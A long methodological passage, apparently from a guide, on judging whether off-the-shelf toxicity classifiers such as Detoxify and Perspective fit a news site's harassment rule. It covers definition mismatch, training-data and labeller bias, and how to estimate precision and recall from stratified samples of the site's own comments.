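Box 5 requires the site's harassment rule to be mainly about insults or name-calling. The rule also covers threats and unwanted contact, however polite, so the site should not use Detoxify to enforce it.

An editor might object that most harassment on the site consists of insults, so the insult clause is worth taking through the tree on its own. The answer at Box 5 is then yes, and the site moves on to how people labelled the data.

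At Box 6, the site finds that the labelling instructions differed from the published definition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood that people will leave, but the instructions required only one of the two. A rater could therefore label "Still writing this crap, Helen?" toxic for rudeness alone, though it might not meet the definition. An operator who trusts the published definition will expect the model to flag fewer kinds of comment than it was trained to flag. The site can answer yes here only if it judges the model by the instructions.

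In Box 7, "rude", "unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave" can be interpreted in many ways. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* describes research in which people interpreted Jigsaw's definition according to their own values.

At Box 8, the site needs to know how the raters understood those terms. Predicting whether people will leave is especially difficult, and researchers dispute whether toxicity drives people away at all. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also cite a Twitter study in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. They conclude that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so the text alone doesn't determine its effect.

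Harassment can still do harm despite these findings, because a quarrel can attract ten new participants while the person under attack leaves. But a rater who sees only the text cannot know who will leave. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues infer from the Twitter study that this part of the definition had little influence on what Perspective classifies as toxic. Their own regression gives some evidence that raters instead judge by insults, name-calling, threats and sarcasm. That helps a site looking for insults, but its rules allow sarcasm, so the answer at Box 8 is a tentative yes.

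Detoxify is therefore a candidate for finding insults but unsuitable for enforcing the whole rule. A candidate still needs testing, because the tree doesn't show how many permitted comments a model would flag. The researchers have not tested the tree with people choosing a model, and they recommend that others do so.

### How badly a mismatched model can perform

Researchers who study politicians have sometimes assumed that a classifier detects what they want to measure. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify to measure incivility in posts by American legislators. The researchers reasoned that people associate incivility with rudeness and that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, so the classifier should pick up incivility. After labelling posts by hand, they chose a cut-off of 0.82 and counted 24,242 uncivil tweets, or 0.8% of the total.

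Gervais, Dye and Chin tested the same assumption for Perspective in 2025. They compared its scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is the same combination of precision and recall as in macro-F1, but for one category only:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that precision and recall are both 0.33, so two-thirds of the flags are wrong and the classifier misses two-thirds of the uncivil tweets. It could also mean a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.2. If a fifth of all tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

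Choosing a different threshold would not have fixed the problem, because 0.33 was the best result at any threshold. Some of the gap may have occurred because politicians' tweets differ from the online comments in Perspective's training data.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reports a similar failure with three American news programmes. People saw significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish them. The differences in its scores between civil and borderline speech were mostly noise. The researchers explain that incivility is subtler than toxicity, which includes slurs, profanity and threats.

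### When the match fails

If the model didn't detect what the news site's rules forbid, it would rank comments in the wrong order. The library comment, which the rules allow, scored 0.86, while the message about seeing Helen at the station might score 0.05. Any threshold low enough to catch that message would also catch the library comment and much of what other readers write.

Suppose 100 of the site's 500 harassing comments a day are harassing only because of who sent them or how often they were sent. A classifier that receives one text at a time could catch these only by accident. Even if it caught all the others, its recall would be about 80%. Moderators who read only flagged comments would not see the ones it missed, and might conclude that the classifier was working well.

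One option is to use a different model. A language model can be given the site's own rule and the thread as well as the comment, but the site would have to test whether it applies the rule as the moderators do. OpenAI's moderation service is less flexible because it has a fixed list of thirteen categories. Some specialised classifiers are better documented. For example, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues mention Stoll, Ziegele and Quiring's models for incivility and impoliteness in German, for which the labelling task included clear definitions of both.

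The site could also give the software a narrower harassment rule than the one readers must follow. The software might act only on explicit threats, for example, and leave the rest to moderators. The editors should write this narrower rule down too, because they will have to test the model against it.

Widening the rule to fit the model instead, perhaps by banning all rudeness, would take away readers' freedom to be rude about a mayor only because the software cannot distinguish a mayor from another reader.

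Finally, the site can leave some or all of the rule to people, which is probably best for the pursuit clause. Helen can report the messages, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining such reports with automated detection, though they warn that groups can coordinate false reports. They also suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose before they post, which would give moderators some evidence of intent. The site's database already records who replies to whom, so a count of replies could alert a moderator when one account keeps replying to another. The count would also flag friends who talk every day, so the moderator would have to read the exchange before acting.

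## Checking the training data and the people who labelled it

Comparing definitions left Detoxify as a candidate for the insult clause only. The operator's next step is to find out which texts a candidate was trained on and who labelled them. This still requires no labelled comments from the site, and the answers suggest which mistakes to look for in testing.

| Question | A bad answer | What to expect on the site |
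|---|---|---|
| Where did the texts come from? | Platforms unlike the site | More errors on the site's own topics and on long comments |
| How did the collectors choose them? | By searching for keywords | Flags on harmless comments that contain related words |
| How many people wrote the abusive texts? | A handful | Missed abuse by everyone else, despite a good published score |
| Which languages and years do they cover? | Not the site's, or only old ones | Missed abuse in other languages and about new events |
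| Who labelled them? | Nobody knows, or people of one background | Flags on ways of speaking the labellers did not know |
| What instructions did the labellers get? | None, or a single line | Scores that follow the labellers' own standards |
| How often did they agree? | Little more than chance | Arbitrary scores for borderline comments |
| How did the creators settle disagreements? | By a bare majority, discarding the votes | High scores for comments that many readers accept |

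### The source of the texts

Most public training data comes from Twitter. Of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 39 contain tweets, six contain Facebook posts and three come from Wikipedia. Comments from news sites are scarcer, though a Slovenian and a Croatian news provider supplied two large sets.

Tweets were limited to 140 characters at first and 280 later, so a classifier trained on them may do worse on a comment three paragraphs long. Large platforms also remove much of the most open abuse, such as direct threats, before researchers collect data, so the training data may contain few of the threats that a news site most wants to catch.

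Of the 63 datasets, 25 include English and none include Russian or Farsi. The period the data covers also matters. Among the datasets compared in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), the hardest to classify was about prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, probably because the other datasets hardly covered that subject. The operator should also ask who the targets of the abuse were. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports that a model's ability to detect hate speech in general carries over only partly to detecting misogyny.

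Some datasets change after publication. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that researchers often release only the posts' identification numbers. Anyone who wants the texts has to download them from the platform, and by then some are no longer available. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset of counter-speech lost more than 60% of its content within a year. The most openly abusive posts are likely to disappear first, so two models documented as using the same dataset may have been trained on different texts.

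### How keyword searches teach a classifier the wrong words

Dataset creators rarely take a purely random sample, because abuse is so rare that they would have to label too many comments to find enough of it. On the invented news site, where 0.5% of comments are harassing, finding 5,000 harassing examples would mean labelling about a million random comments. With five labellers per comment and ten seconds per label, that would take almost 14,000 hours. Creators therefore look where they expect to find abuse. On average, 36.7% of the content in the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed is abusive, while they put the share in ordinary online communities at probably less than 1%.

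The search terms used to find abusive texts also determine what else those texts have in common. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six datasets and looked most closely at about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Researchers used this dataset far more than any other to study abusive language. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to occur alongside abuse, which brought in many tweets about whether women were fit to be football commentators.

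To find the words most closely tied to abuse, Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word *w*,

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse given w) / P(abuse)].

The fraction measures how many times more common abuse is in texts containing the word than in all texts. In another of the six datasets, 14.3% of posts were abusive, but almost 80% of mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, so the fraction is about 5.6. A classifier trained on those posts would probably treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

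In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the words most strongly associated with the abusive label, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 random new ones that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at most about one flag in fourteen was correct. A news site that deleted what this classifier flagged would lose most of the comments on its football pages.

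Earlier researchers missed that their models were treating topic words such as "football" as signs of abuse, because they tested the models on other tweets from the same dataset, where those words were correlated with abuse. Removing just 25 topic words from the data lowered the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.805 to 0.747.

Founta and colleagues built a different Twitter dataset by starting with a random sample and then raising the share of abuse. The words with the highest PMI in that dataset were nearly all swear words, slurs and insults, and "idiot" ranked sixth. This sampling method is much better, but a classifier trained on these tweets would probably still give the library comment a high score.

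### When a few people wrote most of the abuse

Wiegand and colleagues found another fault in Waseem and Hovy's dataset: two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning three people's style and topics, which doesn't help it detect abuse by anyone else.

In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated how far this could go. A program that recognised only two accounts, and called everybody else's tweets harmless, would reach a macro-F1 of 0.87 on the dataset. They then retested two published models that had scored above 0.9:

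| Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| As the developers had done it | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| After correcting errors in the method | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| On tweets by authors absent from the training data | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| On a different Twitter dataset | 0.475 | 0.472 |

The first model's developers let it learn its numerical representations of words from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The second model's developers copied the hateful tweets several times to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so many test tweets had an identical copy in the training set. Neither mistake was apparent from the papers, so an operator who relied on the published scores would have expected a nearly perfect classifier.

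Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the data. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added hateful tweets by other people from another dataset. Trained on about half as many tweets, the two models reached 0.516 and 0.541 on the different Twitter dataset, up from about 0.47.

On a site that deletes whatever a model flags, this improvement would have led to many more wrongful removals. Before the repair, the first model caught only 12.5% of the hateful tweets in that dataset and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. After the repair, it caught 64% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 58% of the others, perhaps because hateful tweets made up a larger share of the new training data. Macro-F1 rose because the model missed far fewer hateful tweets. An operator who wants to avoid wrongful removals needs to know the false positive rate as well as macro-F1.

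### Testing on somebody else's data

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a dataset it did not learn from, because faults specific to one dataset seldom recur in another. They did this with six datasets. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.805 on other tweets from that dataset, but about 0.61 on both Founta and colleagues' tweets and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments scored 0.882 on other comments from the same source and 0.858 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, but only 0.60 to 0.64 on the three datasets built around particular topics.

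The difference seems to come partly from how openly people were abusive. In Jigsaw's data, about 77% of the abusive comments contain a word from a list of abusive words. In the other three datasets, 33% to 51% do, and the rest of the abuse depends on stereotypes, sarcasm and jokes. Wiegand and colleagues used a simpler program than Detoxify, but their results suggest that if the news site uses a model trained on Jigsaw's data, it will probably recognise "you idiot" in most places and miss many insults that contain no rude word.

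A classifier can also transfer poorly between datasets on similar subjects. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, a model trained on one sexism dataset scored 0.87 on that dataset and 0.52 on another sexism dataset. Models trained on all the datasets together did best.

Training a classifier on many datasets helps, but recent work shows that it still does worse on datasets left out of its training. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3, a freely downloadable language model, on 36 English datasets totalling about 650,000 examples. Its scores, mostly macro-F1, averaged 0.703 across 17 tasks. They then trained further versions, each without the training examples from the dataset it would be tested on. The average fell to 0.564, only a little above the 0.504 that Qwen3 scored without any of this training.

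An operator who buys a ready-made model should compare it with the 0.564, because the site's comments were not in the training data either. Scores also varied widely around that average. On one task about hate speech against immigrants and women, the version that had not trained on the task's dataset scored 0.525, below the 0.581 the model scored with no special training.

*PersonaHate* (2026), however, provides some evidence that training texts of a very different origin do not rule a model out. Its models learned only from synthetic text generated with invented personas, and the best of them scored above 0.70 on three of four outside test sets, though a score of 0.70 leaves plenty of errors.

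If a candidate classifier does badly on unfamiliar data, its developer can retrain it on labelled comments from the site. Ren and colleagues' model scored 0.795 on its own dataset but only 0.431 on the English part of another. They retrained it with 500 labelled examples from the new data, and the score rose to 0.510 in English. In separate runs, it rose from 0.366 to 0.608 in French and from 0.254 to 0.684 in Arabic. They attribute the small gain in English to the data, because only about 12% of the English texts were inoffensive. Retraining also lowered the model's score on its original dataset by between 14 and 36 points. This loss hardly matters to a news site with its own copy of a model, but a vendor that uses the same model for every customer could not accept it.

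### The people behind the labels

Operators often cannot find out who labelled a dataset. Of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 27 have no information about the labellers and another 24 have very little. The labelling instructions are missing for 27 datasets and only briefly summarised for 20 more. Twenty-eight datasets were labelled by "experts" or trained workers, but an expert could be a student with modest training, a member of the group under attack or a researcher with a doctorate on prejudice. Founta and colleagues, whose sampling was relatively good, had people in Venezuela label tweets in English. None of the creators systematically recorded whether the labellers had been targets of abuse.

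Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether the choice of labellers changes a classifier. They used 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity, ten workers to a comment. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none. For each comment, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from the men who had rated it and averaged them, then did the same for the women. They trained ten classifiers on the men's averages, ten on the women's and ten on a balanced mixture. Finally, they tested the classifiers on new comments, once with men's labels as the correct answers and once with women's:

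| Trained on | Recall by men's labels | Recall by women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Switching the training labels changed recall by one point, while switching the labels used to score the classifiers changed it by four. Both kinds of classifier missed more of what women considered toxic than of what men did. The paper describes this as more false positives by women's standards, but the false positive rates were about the same, and the difference it measured was in how much abuse the classifiers missed.

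The gap is small and may partly be noise. Comments had fewer female than male raters, so one woman's rating could fill several of the ten places. The researchers chose gender mainly because it let them draw groups of equal size, and they warn against generalising about men and women. For the news site, the more useful result is that a classifier's measured recall depends on whose judgement counts as correct. If only its moderators label the test comments, the site will learn only how well the classifier agrees with them.

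Labellers' beliefs also affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

### Labelling a dialect

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Outsiders may read some of its words, such as reclaimed slurs, as hostile. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one widely used Twitter dataset, and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' dataset.

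Some of this may come from sampling. The first dataset's creators searched for terms from a hate speech database, so they may have collected AAE tweets largely because those tweets contained such terms. Vidgen and Derczynski cite researchers who blame racial bias in datasets partly on this kind of search.

Classifiers trained on the labels made errors of their own, on top of any bias in the labels. The classifier trained on the first dataset flagged as offensive 46% of the tweets in African American English that the dataset's own labellers had not found offensive. The figure was 9% for such tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for language associated with white Americans.

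To separate the labellers' part from the sampling, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Five crowd workers judged each tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third group's instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets:

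| What the workers knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Since the texts were the same in all three conditions, the drop in the first column must come from what the workers knew. In the second column, only the effect of race was statistically significant. A dataset's creators can therefore change many labels by changing the instructions or the wording of the question. An operator who doesn't have the instructions cannot tell which of these results the dataset's labels are closest to.

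The experiment does not show that the lower figures are correct. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling labellers about an author's background can also reinforce their biases. A site that labels its own comments could instead recruit people who speak the dialects its readers write in, and ask them to apply the site's rule rather than say what offends them.

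### Three votes out of five

A dataset's creators usually report how often the labellers agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead because some agreement is luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, and kappa was 0.48, which implies that they would have agreed on about 54% of the tweets by chance alone. Chance produces much more agreement when abuse is rare. Two people who each labelled a random 5% of comments abusive would agree on 90.5% of all comments.

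Low agreement among labellers means many labels depend on who was on the panel. Suppose one reader of the invented site replies to another, "You clearly didn't read the article, genius." Three of five labellers call this abusive, so the dataset's creators label it "abusive". If someone who considered the reply merely sarcastic had replaced one of those three, the label would have been "not abusive".

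The risk of such a flip is easy to calculate. If 60% of all available labellers would call the reply abusive, the probability that at least three out of five do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If 60% of labellers consider a comment abusive, about 32% of randomly chosen five-person panels would label it not abusive by majority vote. With eleven labellers, the figure is still about 25%. The label is much more reliable when 90% consider the comment abusive, since fewer than 1% of five-person panels would label it not abusive.

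Larger panels reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the labellers are drawn from the wrong group. If the labellers were regular readers of the site, used to its tone, perhaps only 30% would object to the reply. Only about 16% of five-person panels would then call it abusive. A model trained on the first panel's label could delete a comment that most of the site's readers accept.

Dataset creators have other ways to settle a disagreement. When Edman and colleagues found the same text in two datasets with conflicting labels, they kept the label that called it hateful or offensive. This affected only 75 examples, but a site that leaves unclear comments up would want the opposite default. Wulczyn and colleagues avoided the choice in their study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. They labelled each comment with the share of workers who saw an attack in it, so the "genius" reply would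 get 0.6.

Some researchers train a model to predict each labeller's answer. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, a single language model has a separate final layer for each labeller, which predicts that person's label. In the other, the model receives the text and a list of numbers representing the labeller, and training adjusts those numbers. In principle, a news site could use such a model to predict how its own moderators, or people from a group that a comment mentions, would judge the comment.

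These predictions are least reliable for the people a majority vote already ignores. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several on hate speech and abuse. They gave each labeller a disagreement score, the average share of other labellers who answered differently. For the "genius" reply, the three who called it abusive would each score 2/4, and the two who did not would each score 3/4. The algorithms made larger errors for labellers with higher scores. The number of ratings a person supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more answers from the dissenters may not solve the problem.

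### What the documentation should disclose

Most of these questions would be easy to answer if developers documented their work. One of three standard formats for doing so is the data statement, which the researchers Bender and Friedman proposed. It should say why a dataset's creators chose its texts, which languages and dialects the texts contain, who wrote and labelled them, and in what setting people were writing. Vidgen and Derczynski based their review partly on this format and found that published descriptions of datasets sometimes lacked the detail needed to fill it in.

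A datasheet covers a dataset's whole history, including how the creators collected and cleaned it, which uses they advise against, and who maintains it. For abuse data, it should list the search terms, the dates, the share of abusive texts and the largest number of texts by any one author. It should also include the full labelling instructions, how closely the labellers agreed, and each labeller's vote on every text.

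A model card describes the finished classifier, including its training data, intended uses, known limits and error rates on named test sets, with separate rates for different groups of people where possible. The operator should check whether any of those test sets came from a source not used in training. The football classifier would have looked good on a card that reported only accuracy on held-back examples from the training dataset.

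Privacy limits what dataset creators can publish, though less than they sometimes think. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of one dataset which tweets shared an author, and the organisers refused to say, partly on privacy grounds. Arango and colleagues argue that creators should at least disclose whether a large portion of the messages comes from the same users, which they can do without naming anyone.

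### When the vendor discloses nothing

An operator who gets no answers about the training data can still look for signs of bad data using only the classifier's output. The operator runs the classifier on a large random sample of the site's comments and calculates, for each common word, how much more often it flags comments containing that word than comments in general. If it flags 2% of all comments but 12% of those containing "referee", the ratio for "referee" is 6. An insult such as "idiot" should have a high ratio, but if a harmless word has one, a moderator can read fifty of the flagged comments containing it to check whether the flags are right.

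The operator can also run the classifier on public datasets that come from different sources and define harassment differently. A poor result on a dataset that resembles the site's content is a warning, but a good result is weaker evidence because a model with undisclosed training data may have been trained on the same texts.

Nobody outside the company can count the authors in a secret dataset, but the site's operator can test the classifier on harassing comments that moderators have already removed, of which there are presumably thousands. The operator can take one from each of several hundred accounts and see how many the classifier catches. If it catches far fewer than the vendor's figures suggest, it is a poor choice for the site, whether because it learned the habits of a few people or because the site's harassment differs from the harassment it was trained on.

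To find out whose standards the training labels reflect, the site can repeat Binns and colleagues' comparison on a small scale. Its moderators and a group of regular commenters label the same few hundred comments under the site's rule, and the site compares the classifier's flags with each group's labels. If the flags match neither group, the original labellers probably applied a different rule. If they match the moderators but not the commenters, the editors have to decide whose reading of the rule should count before they can call any removal wrongful.

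## Measuring errors on a random sample from the place of use

The editors can infer from definitions and training data which mistakes a classifier is likely to make on the news site, but not how many. To find out, they draw a random sample of comments from the site, have trained people label each one under the site's rule, and compare the labels with the classifier's flags. People who use ready-made classifiers often skip this. *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reviewed research on whether measures such as warnings and bans reduce hate speech. None of the reviewed studies that relied on a ready-made classifier included a test of it on the study's own data.

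Ofcom ran a test of this kind on HateXplain, a labelled dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Precision alone would not have shown the difference between Perspective and a model trained on similar posts. Perspective's precision was 0.79 and the other model's was 0.78, but Perspective caught only 13% of the hateful posts, while the other model caught 78%.

### What a 2% error rate does to a comment section

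Take the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 80% of harassing comments and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. If *p* is the prevalence of harassment, *r* the recall and *q* the false positive rate, then

precision = r × p / [r × p + q × (1 − p)].

On the news site, *p* is 0.005, so precision is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0199), the 17% found earlier. On a test set that is half harassment, *p* is 0.5, so precision is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.01), or about 98%.

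The editors could raise the threshold. Suppose that this cuts recall to 40% and the false positive rate to 0.1%:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing comments flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Harassing comments left up | 100 | 300 |
| Permitted comments flagged | 1,990 | about 100 |
| Precision on the site | 17% | 67% |
| Precision on a half-and-half test set | 98% | 99.8% |

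Automatic deletion would wrongly remove about 2,000 comments a day from the site at the lower threshold and about 100 at the higher one. A vendor's brochure with the figures in the last row would make the choice of threshold look unimportant. Even at the higher threshold, a third of the deletions would be wrongful and most of the harassment would stay up. For nine out of ten flags to be right at 80% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 44 permitted comments a day, a false positive rate of 0.045%.

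Plain accuracy shows none of this, since it is 97.9% even at the lower threshold. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object to accuracy as a measure because violations are so rare. The Act, a European law, requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the word, and they argue for reading it as precision and recall. They also warn that a single summary number, such as accuracy or F1, doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

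### Drawing and labelling the comments

The editors should draw the sample from all the comments readers submitted over several weeks, because one big story can fill a single day's comments. They should include comments that moderators or an existing filter removed, since a sample of only what remains on the page would contain too little abuse. Labellers need to see the article and the thread, and for the pursuit clause they also need the account's earlier comments. They should not see the classifier's score, because it might sway them.

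The most thorough examples to follow are two studies of Twitter. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited three labellers for each language or country they studied. The labellers practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Each then labelled 20,000 random tweets, and the study used the majority label for each tweet.

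In a larger audit that built on this work, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 posts. A labeller who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch. A news site has good reason to do the same. Only 12 or 13 of every 2,500 comments on the site would be harassing, so a labeller who approved everything would still agree with a careful colleague about 99.5% of the time.

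The opposite mistake, labelling a permitted comment as harassing, can distort the test at a lower error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the apparent violations are false.

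On the news site, this would happen if a labeller misjudged just one permitted comment in 200. In a random sample of 20,000 comments, about 200 would then be labelled as harassment, half of them wrongly. The classifier would correctly leave up most of the mislabelled comments, but the test would count them as missed harassment. Measured recall would fall from 80% to about 41%, and the editors might lower the threshold in response to a drop caused by labelling errors.

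The remedy is to have a second person reread the comments, which takes about half an hour for 200. In the audit of Twitter, one researcher checked every tweet that at least one labeller had called hateful. This probably removed many false alarms but relied heavily on one person's judgement. A site could have two or three people do the check. It can also correct its prevalence estimate with the formula from the discussion of prior shift, using the labellers' recall and false positive rate instead of the classifier's. Dobi and colleagues recommend this correction once the labellers' false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

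### Finding enough abuse to count

If 0.5% of comments were harassing, the editors would need about 20,000 random comments to find 100 harassing ones. At ten seconds per comment, one person could label them in 56 hours, and having three people label each comment would take 167 hours in total. If the classifier caught 80 of the 100, the editors could estimate its recall at between 71% and 87%. If it caught 16 of only 20, the range would be 58% to 92%.

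Measuring precision takes much less work than measuring recall, because the editors can sample from the flagged comments alone. To measure recall, they also have to look for missed abuse among the 97,610 comments that the classifier did not flag. If nobody labels any of those, the test will find no missed abuse, and recall will appear to be 100%.

The editors can reduce the labelling by sampling more heavily where they expect to find harassment. They sort a day's comments into bands by score, draw a random sample from each band, and count each labelled comment as standing for several others in its band. Suppose that the site flags everything above 0.8 and that moderators label 4,000 comments:

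| Score | Comments in the band | Labelled | Found harassing | Each stands for | Estimated harassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 2,390 | 500 | 84 | 4.8 | 402 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 7,610 | 1,500 | 14 | 5.1 | 71 |
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The estimates add up to 518 harassing comments, of which the classifier flagged 402, so estimated recall is 78%. With a fifth of the labels, the moderators came close to the true figures in this invented case, which are 500 harassing comments and 80% recall.

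Without the weights, we would estimate prevalence at 2.5% (99 harassing comments out of 4,000), five times the real figure, and the false positive rate at 11% instead of 2%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a quick way to build image classifiers, samples by score band but leaves the weights out. The resulting set is fairly balanced and has many hard cases, which suits a stress test, but an editor cannot use unweighted results to predict how many comments a site would wrongly remove.

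The lowest band is the weak point of this design because the one harassing comment found there represents 45 harassing comments in the estimate. If the moderators had happened to find none there, estimated recall would have been 85%, and if they had found two, it would have been 71%. The example therefore assigns half the labels to this band, even though it has the least harassment to find. If the editors skipped it, they would miss polite threats that the classifier scores near zero, such as the message to Helen about the station.

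Sampling by score band still makes estimates steadier on average. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares it with simple random sampling, using a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in records of a central bank's talks with firms. Over 1,000 repeated draws of 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under simple random sampling. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036. Wei and colleagues also found in simulations that sampling by score band reduces the labelling needed to estimate recall. If the classifier ranks comments badly, the method saves less labelling but the estimate stays unbiased, so an editor can use the scores this way without trusting them.

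Pinterest does without bands. It gives each post its own chance of selection, proportional to

views × (score + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, a post with a score of zero could never enter the sample, however abusive it was. Posts that have no score yet get a stand-in, such as the day's median score, for the same reason. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

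Dobi and colleagues include views to measure what share of the content people see breaks the rules. A news site might want this figure too, since far more people read an insult under the top story than one under last month's recipe. For wrongful removals, a plain count of comments seems fairer, because a removal silences a commenter with three readers as much as one with 3,000.

Uneven weights can make an estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues track this effect with an "effective sample size", the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 4,000 labels in the table are equivalent to only about 2,440 equally weighted ones. But they include 99 harassing comments, whereas 2,440 random comments would include about 12, and when violations are rare, the number found usually limits the precision of the estimate.

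### How sure the editors can be

Moderators found 84 harassing comments among the 500 flagged ones they labelled, a precision of 16.8%. Another 500 would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For a share p̂ found in *n* comments, the Wilson interval, which the audit of Twitter used for its removal rates, is

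[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 84 out of 500, this gives a range of 14% to 20%. Even at the top of the range, four out of five automatic deletions would be wrongful, so the editors can reject automatic deletion at this threshold without labelling anything more.

Approving the classifier at a stricter threshold takes more evidence than rejecting it did. Suppose moderators check 30 comments flagged at the higher threshold and all 30 are harassing. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives a range for precision of 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for sampling error. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. At about 300 flags a day, a precision of 89% would mean about 34 wrongful removals a day.

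For recall measured by score band, the editors can use a bootstrap to calculate the interval. A program redraws comments at random from the labelled ones in each band, allowing repeats, and recalculates recall. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, this would work poorly for the lowest band because its labelled sample contains only one harassing comment.

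Both methods assume that the comments are independent. If 60 of the 500 flagged comments came from one quarrel between two readers, the moderators would have less information than 500 independent comments would provide, and the interval would understate the uncertainty. The intervals also don't account for labellers misreading the rule.

### What happened when researchers did this for Twitter

HateDay uses all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period starting on 21 September 2022. Tonneau and colleagues removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates Twitter: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Their labellers classified all 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet was hateful if it attacked people for belonging to a group, including a political group, as in "Greens are vermin".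 On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

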